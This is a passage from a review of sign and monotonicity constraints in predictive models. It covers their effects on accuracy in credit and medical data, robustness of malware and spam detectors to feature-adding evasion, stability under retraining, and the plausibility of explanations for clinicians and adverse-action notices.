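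In the general version, the modeller standardises each feature, gives it the expected sign and adds the features up with equal weights. Dawes compared this with ordinary regression tested on new cases, and with models that had the expected signs but random sizes. The table gives each model's correlation with the outcome:

| Outcome | Cases | Features | Random sizes (average) | Equal weights | Regression |
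|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 861 | 11 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| First-year grades, Illinois | 90 | 10 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty ratings, Oregon | 111 | 3 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Dawes lists the Illinois result twice because two groups of people had tried to predict the same students' grades. If that dataset is counted once, equal weights beat regression on two of three datasets, rather than in three of four comparisons. Regression clearly won on the third, the 861 psychiatric patients, where it had 78 cases per feature. This fits his rule of thumb that regression may need 15 or 20 cases per feature before it outperforms equal weights.

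He also mentions a study in which loan officers judged which 30 of 60 firms would go bankrupt. On average, they classified 74 per cent of the firms correctly, and linear models in other studies of the same task were correct about 78 per cent of the time. Predicting bankruptcy only from a low ratio of assets to liabilities was correct for 80 per cent of the firms.

Equal weights can work well because predictions are much less sensitive to the sizes of the coefficients than to their signs. If x₁ and x₂ are standardised and uncorrelated, doubling one weight and halving the other to turn x₁ + 2x₂ into 2x₁ + x₂ gives scores that have a correlation of 0.80 with the originals. If the features have a correlation of 0.5, the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.93. Changing the sign of one weight to turn x₁ + x₂ into x₁ − x₂ gives scores that have zero correlation with the originals, whatever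 the correlation between the features.

Wainer (1976), in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, tried to show that equal weights lose little even when the correct coefficients are known. When features are standardised and uncorrelated, replacing a true coefficient β with another value *a* reduces the explained variance by (β − *a*)². He assumed that k coefficients were uniformly distributed between 0.25 and 0.75, replaced each with 0.5, and calculated an expected loss of k/96.

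The correct value is twice as large, k/48, because a uniform distribution of width 0.5 has a variance of 0.5²/12 = 1/48. His assumptions also fit only a few features, because each explains about 27 per cent of the outcome's variance on average, so four would typically explain more than 100 per cent. With three features, the correct weights explain about 81 per cent and equal weights lose about 6 percentage points, which is modest but not negligible.

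The argument also requires the modeller to know the direction of every feature's effect. Wainer advises leaving out features whose direction is unclear and warns that a persistent negative weight may indicate a suppressor. The evidence from Dawes shows that correct signs carry much of the useful information, but it doesn't measure the effect of adding sign constraints to a regression, because equal weights are much more restrictive than sign constraints.

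### Why the results differ

The experiments that report an AUC allow a rough comparison. The following table arranges them by the number of training cases per feature:

| Dataset | Training cases per feature | Price in AUC |
|---|---|---|
| River water | 1 | −6.5% |
| Yeast proteins | 1 | −15.4% to −1.2% |
| German Credit | 35 | 0.3% |
| Polish Bankruptcy | 115 | 2.4% |
| Taiwan Credit | 913 | 1.1% |
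| Give Me Some Credit | 10,500 | 0.2% |
| Lending Club | about 104,000 | 0.1% |

The first two rows come from support vector machines and the others from boosted trees, so the rows differ in more than the number of cases. Still, the large gains where there is one case per feature agree with the theory, which predicts that correct signs help most when the data determine the coefficients poorly. Penalizing large coefficients more heavily might achieve some of the same gain without any knowledge of the signs.

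The accuracy losses at the bottom of the table are probably small because the constraints were nearly correct and so changed little. Koklev suggests instead that constraints on large datasets reduce variance, which offsets the bias they introduce. But with 100,000 cases or more and at most ten features, there is little variance left to reduce. Wrong constraints can still reduce accuracy on large samples, and the two largest datasets had the largest losses when he reversed the directions of the constraints.

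The number of constrained features doesn't explain the pattern either. Koklev proposes that the loss may depend on the ratio of constrained features to sample size. The Polish data have one constrained feature for every 179 training cases and German Credit has one for every 175, yet their average losses were 2.4 and 0.3 per cent. The German estimate is uncertain, but it doesn't support the hypothesis. The share of features constrained is no better a guide, since Give Me Some Credit had almost the same share as the Polish data (60 and 64 per cent) but a loss of only 0.2 per cent. Still, constraining many features creates more chances for a direction to be wrong and leaves fewer unconstrained features to compensate.

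How the modeller chose the directions may therefore matter more than how many there are. Koklev checked his directions against the training data, but Altendorf and colleagues did not, and on one of their five datasets the directions they chose did not match the data. Even correct directions can reduce accuracy if the software enforces them too strictly, or if the true relationship contains small reversals that a flexible model could learn.

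The choice of measure can change the conclusion about the same pair of models. Altendorf and colleagues counted correct classifications. On the surgery data, a rule that predicts survival for everyone is right about 74 per cent of the time, but its AUC is no better than chance. The AUC depends only on the order of the predictions, so it suits a lender who accepts a fixed number of the safest applicants. A lender who sets interest rates from the predicted probabilities also needs the Brier score. For an analyst who can investigate only a few companies, the relevant result for the Polish data is the loss of about 15 per cent in the area under the precision-recall curve.

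## Do the constraints make a classifier more robust?

Most of the accuracy experiments tested models on cases that resembled the training data. A constraint that lowers accuracy there can still be worthwhile if it protects the model under worse conditions. This protection goes by the name of robustness, a word with four separate meanings:

- Robustness to manipulation: nobody can get a different decision by deliberately altering a case.
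- Robustness to noise: errors in the features or the training labels do little damage.
- Robustness to population change: the model still works in a later period or for a different group of people.
- Robustness to retraining: a new training sample gives much the same model.

There is a proof that the constraints make a classifier more robust to one form of manipulation, and many experiments support it. Few studies directly compare constrained and unconstrained models on the other three meanings of robustness.

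### Why added features can't hide a malicious file

The proof comes from malware detection. A detector computes a score f(x) from a file's features and flags the file if the score is at least τ. Suppose the score never falls when a feature's value increases.

1. Adding features to a flagged file x gives a file x′ with every feature at least as high, so f(x′) ≥ f(x).
2. Since f(x) ≥ τ, it follows that f(x′) ≥ τ, and the detector flags x′ as well.

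This holds for any number of additions, even if the attacker knows the model completely.

*Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (Fleshman, Raff and colleagues, 2018) explains how the constraint affects a logistic regression with yes-or-no features. If no coefficient is negative, the weighted sum can't be negative either, so the model needs a negative constant to label anything harmless. It flags a file when the coefficients of the file's suspicious features add up to more than the size of that constant. Features typical of harmless files get a coefficient of zero. They influence the constant during training but can't lower a file's score afterwards.

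In credit scoring, an expert chooses a feature's direction according to its effect on risk, but in security the direction depends on which changes an attacker can easily make. In *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018) kept only those features of an earlier detector that an attacker can't easily change, or can easily change in only one direction. This left about 100,000 of the 200,000 features.

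Incer and colleagues first had to recode some features. They replaced the number of file operations with yes-or-no features such as "at least 32 files opened". They also coded a trusted digital signature as 0 and its absence as 1, because an attacker can easily remove a signature but not obtain one.

### The cost in malware detection

Incer and colleagues used 1.1 million executable files scanned between 2011 and 2014 by VirusTotal, a service that runs files through many antivirus programs. For each of five dates, they trained XGBoost models on 500,000 earlier scans and tested them on the next 40,000. The monotone model detected 61.9 per cent of the malware with a false positive rate of 1.0 per cent, while an ordinary model detected 74.6 per cent with a false positive rate of 0.9 per cent.

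They call this gap of about 13 percentage points the "cost of security". But the ordinary model also used the features they had dropped from the monotone model, so the gap reflects both the constraint and the loss of half the features.

A detector can recover most of the loss by flagging a file if either model does. At one of the five dates, this combination detected 73 per cent of the malware, almost as much as the ordinary model alone, with a false positive rate of about 1 per cent. The monotone model flagged 56 per cent of the malware, and adding features can't hide those files, though it might hide the other 17 per cent, which only the ordinary model flagged.

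Microsoft uses a similar arrangement in its Defender antivirus. In late 2018 it began running monotone logistic regressions alongside its unconstrained models. The company acknowledged in about 2019 that the monotone models detect less malware overall. But one of the three then in use blocked malware that no other model blocked, on an average of 200,000 devices a month. This suggests that the models are useful in practice, though Microsoft gives neither their false positive rate nor the share of this malware that attackers had disguised.

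Fleshman and colleagues measured the loss of accuracy on the same features, with and without non-negative weights, for two malware detectors and two collections of e-mails. They also measured how often malicious files or messages escaped detection after an attacker with full knowledge of the model had added content:

| Task | Accuracy, unconstrained | Accuracy, constrained | Escaped, unconstrained | Escaped, constrained |
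|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware, neural network | 94.1% | 89.4% | 95.4% | 0.6% |
| Malware, logistic regression | 95.5% | 91.1% | 100% | 0% |
| Spam, 2006 | 96.5% | 82.6% | 100% | 0% |
| Spam, 2007 | 99.7% | 93.6% | 100% | 0% |

For malware, most of the loss comes from missed malicious files. The constrained neural network found 88.8 per cent of them, compared with 97.2 per cent without the constraint, while its precision hardly changed. A model that relies only on suspicious features classifies a malicious file with few of them as harmless. The loss on the 2006 e-mails is much larger and would be hard to accept in a filter that rarely faces this attack.

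Since the strict rule discards useful evidence, Kouzemtchenko (2018), in *Defending Malware Classification Networks Against Adversarial Perturbations with Non-Negative Weight Restrictions*, tried to relax it. The data were 129,013 Android apps, 5,560 of them malicious. Instead of forbidding negative weights, the relaxed version charges 0.67 times the absolute value of each one during training:

| Network | Malware missed | False positive rate | Escaped after additions |
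|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 6.29% | 0.21% | 96.7% |
| Penalty on negative weights | 11.15% | 1.71% | 18.86% |
| No negative weights | 6.29% | 0.75% | 0% |

The relaxed network was worse than the strict one on every measure. Penalizing the squares of the negative weights gave no meaningful protection. Kouzemtchenko suspected that later layers might magnify small negative weights, but penalties designed to prevent this did not significantly improve the results. The strict network missed no more malware than the unconstrained one, but it raised three to four times as many false alarms.

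The same experiments show the advantage of a proof over a good test result. Kouzemtchenko also tried defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the softened predictions of the first. This seemed to reduce the share of files that escaped detection to 3.4 per cent. But when the second network was tested on altered files that had fooled the undefended one, it misclassified 95.3 per cent of them, which shows that the defence had mainly made successful changes harder to find.

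Monotonicity can also help when nobody is attacking. In *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection*, Chistyakov, Lobacheva and colleagues (2018), most of them at the antivirus company Kaspersky, classified programs from logs of their actions. In their monotone models, each new log line can only raise the score. On complete logs, the best of these models had an AUC of 0.994, against 0.999998 without the constraint. The unconstrained model ranked about two in a million pairs of malicious and benign programs in the wrong order, and the monotone one about six in a thousand.

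In real use, a detector has to stop a harmful program while it is running, so it should be evaluated on the highest score each program reaches at any point. By this standard, the unconstrained model's AUC fell to 0.511, close to chance, because its score rose and fell as the log grew. The monotone model's AUC stayed the same because its score is always highest at the end. The comparison puts the unconstrained model at a disadvantage, since it was trained only on complete logs. Chistyakov and colleagues argue that adding partial logs to the training data would not solve the problem, because a malicious program may have done nothing harmful by the time a partial log ends, which makes the correct label unclear.

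### Properties beyond monotonicity

*Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2021) extends the approach to other guarantees. After each round of training, a formal verifier checks the classifier for violations of the required property, and the next round must correct any it finds. This repeats until there are none. The resulting property is global, meaning it holds for every input, not just those near the test cases.

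One of these properties limits how far an attacker can move the score by altering a feature that is easy to raise or lower. Another requires that when the detector classifies a case as malicious with at least 98 per cent confidence, altering one easily changed feature can't reverse the decision. Incer and colleagues had to discard such features, whereas Chen and colleagues can keep them and limit their influence.

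They tested the method on Twitter accounts, using features such as the number of followers, which is expensive for a spammer to increase:

| Model | Spam accounts detected | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, unconstrained | 87.0% | 2.3% |
| XGBoost, monotone | 86.7% | 2.7% |
| Verified model, monotone | 83.2% | 3.2% |
| Verified model, five properties | 81.6% | 2.4% |

For monotonicity alone, XGBoost with its built-in constraint is more accurate than the verified models and much faster to train. The verified models for this dataset took a median of 29 hours, compared with about a minute for ordinary XGBoost. But they can enforce the other properties, which XGBoost can't. Monotone XGBoost lost little accuracy, so the constraint need not lower it by 13 percentage points. The constraint applied to only six of the 15 features, and the model kept the other nine.

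### What the guarantee leaves open

The guarantee covers only added features, so an attacker can still lower the score by removing or replacing suspicious ones. This may require rewriting the program or giving up some of its functions, so Incer and colleagues aim to make evasion harder rather than impossible. The guarantee also does not cover malicious files that the detector already misses, or attackers who tamper with the training data. Added features cannot lower the score, but they can raise it and make a harmless file look malicious.

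The proof covers changes to features, but an attacker changes files, so it applies only if adding content to a file never lowers a constrained feature. The constrained neural network of Fleshman and colleagues did not meet this condition, which explains the 0.6 per cent of files that escaped detection. Its input had a fixed length, so adding content to a file reduced the padding, and the network had learned to raise the malware score slightly for padding. Forcing padding to have no effect on the score would close this gap.

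A more general failure appears in Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*. They trained models on EMBER, a standard set of several thousand features, and on 40 features that they had chosen because an attacker without the program's source code can't easily reduce them. They then ran eight automated attacks on 200 correctly detected malicious files and counted how many stayed detected under all eight:

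| Model | AUC, chosen features | Still detected | AUC, EMBER | Still detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, unconstrained | 92.3% | 99.0% | 97.5% | 75.0% |
| Boosted trees, monotone | 76.2% | 100% | 92.7% | 73.5% |
| Neural network, unconstrained | 89.9% | 100% | 91.6% | 82.0% |
| Neural network, monotone | 69.0% | 100% | 87.4% | 71.5% |

On EMBER, the monotone models were no harder to evade than the others. Many EMBER features are proportions, and adding one kind of content lowers the proportion of every other kind. An attacker can therefore lower constrained features by adding content, so the proof does not apply.

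On the chosen features, the monotone trees lost 16 points of AUC and detected only two more of the 200 files under attack. Most of the measured protection came from the choice of features. The constraint adds a proof that also covers attacks outside the test, as long as they can't reduce the feature values. The unconstrained network also resisted every attack, but zero failures in 200 files is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 1.5 per cent for those attacks and is weak evidence about new ones.

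Gimenez and colleagues also prove a converse, that any robust detector can be rewritten as a monotone function of suitably transformed features. This is of limited help because the transformed feature can simply be the detector's own yes-or-no decision. The practical difficulty is finding good features without already having a robust detector.

The ERDALT method uses examples of attacks to learn linear combinations of the original features that none of those attacks lowers, and then applies a monotone network to the combinations. On EMBER, this kept 96.0 per cent of the files detected with an AUC of 93.0 per cent, both better than the unconstrained network. The guarantee covers only the kinds of change in the examples. A simpler method dropped every feature that an observed attack had lowered. Unconstrained boosted trees then resisted all the attacks with an AUC of 93.8 per cent, and adding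 the monotonicity constraint reduced the AUC to 86.7 per cent.

Assumptions about what attackers can do may also be wrong or go out of date. Incer and colleagues assume a trusted signature is hard to obtain, and trust only signers with at least 100 harmless programs and no malicious ones in the training data. Microsoft reports several families of malware with valid certificates, and its own monotone models do not use certificates.

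### Noisy inputs and labels

Monotonicity fixes the direction in which an error in a feature changes the prediction, but it doesn't limit the size of the change. A model that predicts a risk of 0.1 below an income threshold and 0.9 above it would be monotone, but a tiny recording error near the threshold could still change the decision. Chen and colleagues formally checked whether small changes in the features cause only limited changes in the score, and monotone XGBoost failed this requirement on all three of their datasets.

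Knowing the direction of an input's effect still helps when its exact value is uncertain. If a borrower has missed between one and three payments, a monotone model's prediction for the true number must lie between its predictions for one and three. An unconstrained model's prediction for two missed payments could lie outside that range.

Unconstrained models often respond in the wrong direction. *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* tested models trained on artificial data, in which higher exposure always means higher risk, by randomly increasing their inputs. The unconstrained models' scores fell in 9 to 14 per cent of the tests on one dataset and 32 to 41 per cent on another. The monotone models' scores never fell. Training with a penalty on violations reduced the rates only to about 6 and 29 per cent.

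In theory, a correct sign constraint should become more useful as errors in the training labels increase, because these errors make the estimated coefficients less certain. The formula for a single clipped coefficient gives a reduction in squared error of about 4 per cent if the true value is two standard errors above zero. If label errors double the standard error and leave the true value unchanged, the reduction is about 24 per cent.

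But some monotone methods are sensitive to wrong labels. Suppose the records wrongly list a very safe borrower as having defaulted. A method that must reproduce every training label would then have to predict default for everyone who is at least as risky on every feature. *Label Noise Filtering Techniques to Improve Monotonic Classification* (2018) therefore removes suspect cases before training. *Fuzzy k-Nearest Neighbors with monotonicity constraints* (2020) found that its method worked considerably better than an earlier monotone one when many labels were wrong. Because both methods were monotone, this comparison can't show whether the constraint helps. Direct comparisons with unconstrained models under label noise are hard to find.

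### A change in the population

A monotonicity constraint that holds for every input also holds for every future population. But even if the constrained directions are correct, the model can still predict badly, for instance if defaults become much more common among all borrowers.

The most direct evidence comes from Incer and colleagues, who also tested their older models on newer files. These are the detection rates on files from June 2014, with false positive rates in brackets:

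| Date of training | Monotone, fewer features | Ordinary, all features |
|---|---|---|
| March 2013 | 44.3% (4.6%) | 46.6% (3.8%) |
| July 2013 | 45.1% (5.5%) | 47.9% (4.0%) |
| November 2013 | 35.8% (2.1%) | 47.3% (1.3%) |
| February 2014 | 32.7% (0.6%) | 44.8% (0.4%) |
| June 2014 | 57.2% (1.1%) | 76.9% (0.9%) |

The ordinary model's lead shrank from about 20 percentage points when both models were new to about two when they were 15 months old, but it still detected more malware and raised fewer false alarms in every row. The constraint and the smaller feature set did not prevent the models from going out of date. Gimenez and colleagues tested their models on malware families absent from the training data, and there too the monotone models had lower AUCs. In both studies, the directions of the constraints reflected how hard each feature was to change, so there was little reason to expect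 the constraints to improve predictions for new kinds of malware.

The results are more favourable where the assumed directions match the true relationship. On the artificial exposure data, *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* found that its monotone network lost less performance under shifted inputs than comparable unconstrained networks. A simpler monotone model lost even less. On real Lending Club loans from later years, Koklev found that the constraints made almost no difference to performance.

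In *Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring*, Tan (2026) tested models under a severe change, training them on American mortgages from a boom and testing them on loans from a crisis. Default rates differed sevenfold between the two. Adding monotone summaries of each borrower's history helped or harmed predictions depending on the random seed. The summaries became useful only when the model could adjust them to unemployment and house prices, which raised the AUC by 0.006 to 0.013 in a replication on a second set of mortgages. These comparisons are mainly between constrained models, so they don't measure the constraint's own effect.

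A constraint that wasn't binding in training makes no difference in the new population either. If it was binding, the result depends on whether the forbidden pattern persists. In the late-payments example, the unconstrained coefficients were −0.28 and 0.72, and the constrained ones 0 and 0.5. The table shows the avoidable squared error of each model in several new populations, as a share of the outcome's original variance. The correlation between the features stays at 0.8:

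| True coefficients in the new population | Unconstrained model | Constrained model |
|---|---|---|
| −0.28 and 0.72 (no change) | 0 | 0.028 |
| −0.50 and 0.72 | 0.049 | 0.122 |
| 0 and 0.50 | 0.028 | 0 |
| 0.20 and 0.50 | 0.108 | 0.040 |

The constraint helps if the negative effect was peculiar to the old population, but harms if the effect is real and persists or grows in the new one. It can also help when cases that used to be rare become more common. In a recession, for instance, many more people would be several months behind on a bill, so the unconstrained model's mistake in the Taiwanese credit-card data would affect many more decisions.

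A constraint can also become wrong after training. If a feature's true effect changes from positive to negative, a constraint that previously had no effect will prevent the retrained model from learning the new relationship. Tan's data on American Express customers suggest that directions vary between groups. Tan took the directions of 15 features from the training data and had to reverse two when training on customers of all kinds. Tan had to reverse four when holding back the 30 per cent of customers with the most severe histories for testing.

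Research on a different type of constraint supports the same conclusion. *Modeling the Data-Generating Process is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) compared two rules that make a model's internal features independent of an attribute that may change between populations. Neither rule was best under all three types of change tested. Which rule worked depended on how the attribute was related to the outcome.

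### Retraining on a new sample

A sign constraint makes a coefficient more stable whether or not the sign is correct. If the constraint has the wrong sign and the true value is far from zero, the estimate is zero in nearly every sample, so it is stable but wrong. Similar results across retrainings are therefore not evidence that a constraint is correct.

The constraint also prevents only one kind of instability, the reversal of a coefficient's sign. In samples where chance would have reversed the sign, the feature drops out of the model instead, so the reasons a lender gives for its decisions could still change after retraining.

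Sign constraints may have little instability to remove from strong features. *Limited Structural Reliability in Public Educational Prediction Benchmarks* (2026) refitted linear models on 100 random selections of 80 per cent of the cases in each of three datasets about students. Among the ten features with the largest coefficients, none changed sign in more than 4 per cent of the fits. The true instability is probably greater, because any two selections share most of their cases and weaker features change sign more easily.

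Predictions for individuals can vary even when the signs stay the same. *Bootstrapping-based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2026) retrained medical models on resampled data. In a dataset of seriously ill hospital patients, 58 per cent of a standard model's predictions differed significantly from the median prediction of the retrained models. Training the model for stability reduced this to 40 per cent, and averaging many models stabilised the predictions further. The study did not test sign constraints, so it is unclear whether they would improve stability as much.

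The experiment on car prices comes closest to a direct test. The features uniLasso chose varied less between random subsets of the data than those the lasso chose. But uniLasso differs from the lasso in more than its sign rule, so the rule may not explain the smaller variation.

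## Do the constraints make a model more transparent?

People who call a constrained model more transparent may mean any of three things:

- **Comprehension:** a person can follow how the model gets from the facts of a case to its prediction.
- **Plausibility:** a person who knows the subject finds the model's behaviour sensible.
- **Faithfulness:** an explanation of a prediction correctly describes what the model did.

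A model can have one of these properties without the others. A five-line scoring system that lowers the risk for each missed payment is easy to follow but implausible. A letter that blames a refusal on missed payments is plausible but unfaithful if the model refused the loan for another reason.

Sign and monotonicity constraints mainly make a model's behavior more plausible. They help people understand the model in a limited way, because people know the direction of a constrained feature's effect without inspecting the model. A linear model may also become shorter, since a binding sign constraint usually removes the feature. But a boosted model with 500 trees is as hard to read with constraints as without them. In *Constrained machine learning models for credit default prediction*, constraints corrected implausible effects of the FICO score, while the ranking of features by importance stayed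 much the same.

Constraints don't make an explanation method more faithful in general. The one important exception is a model that is monotone in every feature.

### Rules that doctors would follow

Pazzani, Mani and Shankle (1997), in *Comprehensible Knowledge-Discovery in Databases*, tested whether constraints make doctors more willing to use a model. Their algorithm learned lists of if-then rules for detecting early dementia from a patient's age, sex, education and answers to two short cognitive tests. One unconstrained list classified patients as normal if they had more than five years of education, did not know the date and could not name a nearby street, even though the last two conditions are signs of impairment.

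The constrained version of the algorithm could use a wrong answer only as evidence of impairment and a right answer only as evidence of normality. It also had to treat the risk of impairment as rising with age and falling with education. In each of 50 trials, Pazzani and colleagues trained both versions on 210 patients and tested them on 105. Accuracy was 90.7 per cent with constraints and 90.6 per cent without. The unconstrained lists averaged 4.65 conditions, of which 2.13 went in the wrong direction. The constrained lists were only slightly shorter, averaging 4.30 conditions. Reversing all the constraints lowered accuracy to 88.1 per cent.

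Two neurologists then rated 16 lists of each type, in random order, for how willing they would be to follow them in screening patients. The scale ran from 0 to 10:

| Average rating | Without constraints | With constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Neurologist involved in the project | 3.25 | 5.56 |
| Independent neurologist | 0.25 | 2.38 |

Both differences were statistically significant. The neurologists' ratings also correlated more strongly with a list's number of violations (0.43 in absolute value for one neurologist and 0.62 for the other) than with its number of conditions (0.21 and 0.02).

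There were only two raters, and one of them knew that the project aimed to produce comprehensible rules. The independent neurologist's ratings are therefore the better evidence, and they rose only from almost complete refusal to strong reluctance. The reason may be rules like the last one in an example constrained list, which classifies anyone with more than 17 years of education as normal, even a patient who answers every question wrong. No doctor would follow this rule, even though each of its conditions points in the expected direction.

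The same three researchers extended the work to a second task, assessing the risk of intellectual disability, in *Acceptance of Rules Generated by Machine Learning among Medical Experts* (2001). Constrained rules were again at least as accurate as unconstrained ones, and experts were on average more willing to use them.

### The prostate cancer study

Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025), in *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, studied the question with modern boosted trees and far more data. They used the records of 85,432 American men diagnosed with prostate cancer in 2004 or 2005 and treated with surgery or radiation therapy. The models used 23 features to predict whether a man would be alive ten years after treatment. Of the men in the dataset, 74.9 per cent were.

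To find the directions, the team asked five clinicians how an increase in each feature would affect survival if all the others stayed fixed. They kept the features on which a majority agreed and discussed these with their main clinical collaborator. This left nine features, all of which should lower the chance of survival:

- age and the number and severity of other illnesses
- four measures of cancer stage
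- the level of prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a protein in the blood
- two Gleason grades, which describe how abnormal the cancer cells look

Vallon and colleagues trained XGBoost models on 68,345 patients and tested them on the other 17,087. The AUC was 0.77 both with and without the constraints. They then drew a partial dependence plot for each feature by setting it to the same value for every test patient, averaging the predictions, and repeating this for each possible value. In the constrained model the curves only fell, but in the unconstrained model predicted survival rose and fell irregularly with tumour stage, PSA and one of the Gleason grades. The irregularities appeared even at values common in the training data, so scarce data can't be the whole explanation.

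These plots show averages, so a curve could fall steadily even if the prediction rises for some patients. XGBoost's split checks and leaf limits prevent this in the constrained model, but the plots may understate the number of violations in the unconstrained one.

The team also trained models on smaller random samples of patients, using 18 sizes from 100 to 8,000 and drawing 300 samples of each size. The constrained models predicted better than the unconstrained ones only with 100 and 200 patients. With 300 or more patients, the two types performed about equally well. Constraints in the reverse direction made the models worse at every size.

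The two models performed equally well but behaved differently. Vallon and colleagues measured how far the models' predictions differed, how often they ranked a pair of patients differently, and how much their explanations differed. All three differences shrank as the training sample grew but levelled off above zero, which is another sign of underspecification.

### Could clinicians recognise the constrained model?

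Vallon and colleagues then tested whether clinicians would prefer the constrained model when they saw only each model's explanations for individual patients. The explanations used SHAP values, which split the difference between a patient's prediction and the average prediction into a contribution from each feature. For each patient, a clinician saw two bar charts, one per model, showing the size and direction of the five most important features' contributions. The clinician chose the chart that seemed to show the better prediction and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

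Six clinicians watched a ten-minute training video and took a ten-question test of their understanding. Each then judged 36 patients, for a total of 216 choices. The models were trained on samples of 400 patients, a size at which both types predicted about equally well. The team deliberately chose pairs of models with very different explanations, and took half of the patients from those for whom the explanations differed most.

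The main result is that the odds of choosing the constrained model rose with the SHAP distance, the total difference between the two models' SHAP values for a patient. For each additional unit of distance, the odds rose by about 34 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 3 to 76 per cent (log-odds coefficient 0.2947, standard error 0.137, p = 0.031). The distance averaged about 5. Vallon and colleagues conclude that clinicians can tell the models apart more easily when the explanations differ more.

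The overall result, reported in an appendix, is less encouraging. Clinicians chose the constrained model only 47.7 per cent of the time (confidence interval 41.2 to 54.2 per cent), so they showed no overall preference for the model that followed their profession's expectations. Their average confidence was nearly the same whether they chose the constrained model (2.62) or the other one (2.65).

The evidence for the positive slope is also weaker than it looks from the p-value. The regression adjusted for which of nine pairs of models produced the charts. Without that adjustment, the average distance was 5.42 when clinicians chose the constrained model and 4.88 when they did not, and the confidence intervals for these averages overlap widely. The regression did not adjust for differences between clinicians. Only one clinician saw each patient, so the study can't show whether two experts would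 have agreed.

The neurologists in the dementia study may have reacted more strongly because they saw complete rules, in which a wrong direction is obvious. It is usually hard to see in a SHAP chart. If the bar for a PSA of 12 points towards lower survival, the clinician learns that this value counted against the patient compared with the average, but not whether a PSA of 14 would have lowered the prediction further or raised it. Whether people prefer constrained models may therefore depend on whether they are shown how the prediction changes with the feature.

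### The duty to give reasons for refusing credit

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles applicants who are refused credit to the specific reasons. The American Bar Association's *Adverse Action Notice Compliance Considerations for Creditors That Use AI* reports guidance from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, that lenders who use complex algorithms must also give these reasons. In a further circular, from September 2023, the bureau warned such lenders not to rely on its sample forms if the forms fail to give the specific and accurate reasons.

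For credit scores, the Fair Credit Reporting Act adds a requirement to list up to four key factors that lowered a person's score, in order of importance (quoted in McBurnett, 2019, *Predictive Models with Explanatory Concepts*). McBurnett also quotes the Federal Reserve's statement that its lending rules don't require or endorse any particular method of credit analysis.

European law sets a similar standard. An Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a contract worth ten euros a month because of an automated credit assessment, and the case reached the Court of Justice of the European Union. According to SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), a blog article, the court ruled in February 2025 that the customer was entitled to a description of "the procedure and principles actually applied". The description had to let her understand which of her data the assessment used and how,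 and handing over the algorithm would not be enough.

Crosman (2026) reports in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* that, from 1 January 2027, Colorado will require banks to disclose their use of AI in decisions that affect customers, show refused applicants all the data the AI used, and let them correct errors.

These duties mainly concern faithfulness, so a lender could meet them with an unconstrained model if the stated reasons were the real ones. But a true reason can be useless or misleading to the applicant if the model's behaviour is implausible.

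### How a true reason can give bad advice

Lenders often find the reasons for a low score with a method called points below maximum. In a linear model, the points lost on feature j are

points lost = wⱼ × (best value of xⱼ − actual value of xⱼ)

where the best value is the one that gives the highest score. Suppose each missed payment lowers a credit score by 20 points and each percentage point of a credit limit in use lowers it by 1. A borrower with three missed payments who uses 80 per cent of the limit loses 60 points for the first feature and 80 for the second. The notice would therefore list the use of the credit limit first and missed payments second.

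Suppose the coefficient for the amount past due has the wrong sign, so that owing more raises the score. The best value is then the largest amount in the range, and the borrower loses points for owing too little. The notice would list "amount past due" as a reason. The borrower would naturally take this as advice to pay the debt, but paying it would lower the score.

In *Comparative Analysis of Machine Learning Credit Risk Model Interpretability*, McBurnett, Turner and colleagues (2021) found this pattern in an unconstrained neural network for car loans to high-risk borrowers, trained with 56 features on a sample of 200,000 people. For the consumer they plotted, the score rose with the total amount past due. It also rose at first, then fell, as more time passed since the person had last paid instalment loans as agreed. A constrained network with the same features showed neither pattern.

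McBurnett and colleagues found similar behaviour in an unconstrained XGBoost model of personal loans in Europe, which gave one consumer a higher score for having high loan payments relative to income. Their constrained neural network was almost as accurate, with an AUC of about 0.711 against 0.712 for XGBoost. They did not try XGBoost's own monotonicity constraints, so the comparison is not a reason to prefer a neural network. The small difference is consistent with Koklev's finding that monotonicity constraints reduce accuracy only slightly on most credit datasets.

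In the car loan study, 99.79 per cent of the unconstrained network's reasons differed in content or order from the constrained network's. This figure is less informative than it looks because, with 56 overlapping features, two equally sensible models could easily rank the reasons differently. A fairer test would also compare two constrained networks trained on different samples. All the researchers worked for Equifax, a credit bureau that markets the constrained network, so they had an interest in the result.

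They also claim too much when they say that a consumer who acts on the reasons will always get a better score. Monotonicity guarantees only that improving one constrained feature, with the others fixed, won't lower the score. The score may not change, or may rise too little for the loan to be approved. Real actions also affect several features at once. A borrower who closes a credit card to reduce the number of open accounts also loses that card's credit limit, and so uses a larger share of the remaining credit. Using a larger share could lower the score by more than having fewer accounts raises it.

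### A constraint doesn't make an explanation faithful

Some lenders explain a complex model with a simpler stand-in. McBurnett and colleagues tested this on a constrained network with 30 features by fitting a logistic regression to the same features. For people whom the network scored at 400, the regression's scores ranged from 348 to 563. The regression's reasons differed in content or order from the network's in 95 per cent of cases. For one consumer, the regression's main reason was high use of credit cards, which was not among the network's top four. The network was monotone throughout, but this didn't make the regression's explanations any more accurate.

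Zest AI, which sells software for building and explaining lending models, makes the opposite commercial case in *Model explainability reexplained* (2025). It argues that lenders can give accurate reasons without restricting themselves to "interpretable" models, and cites its own experiment. The general point is sound, since a good explanation method can describe an unconstrained model correctly. In the example of the amount past due, however, a lender sending an accurate notice would have to tell borrowers that they owe too little. Better explanation software can reveal this problem, but fixing it requires changing the model.

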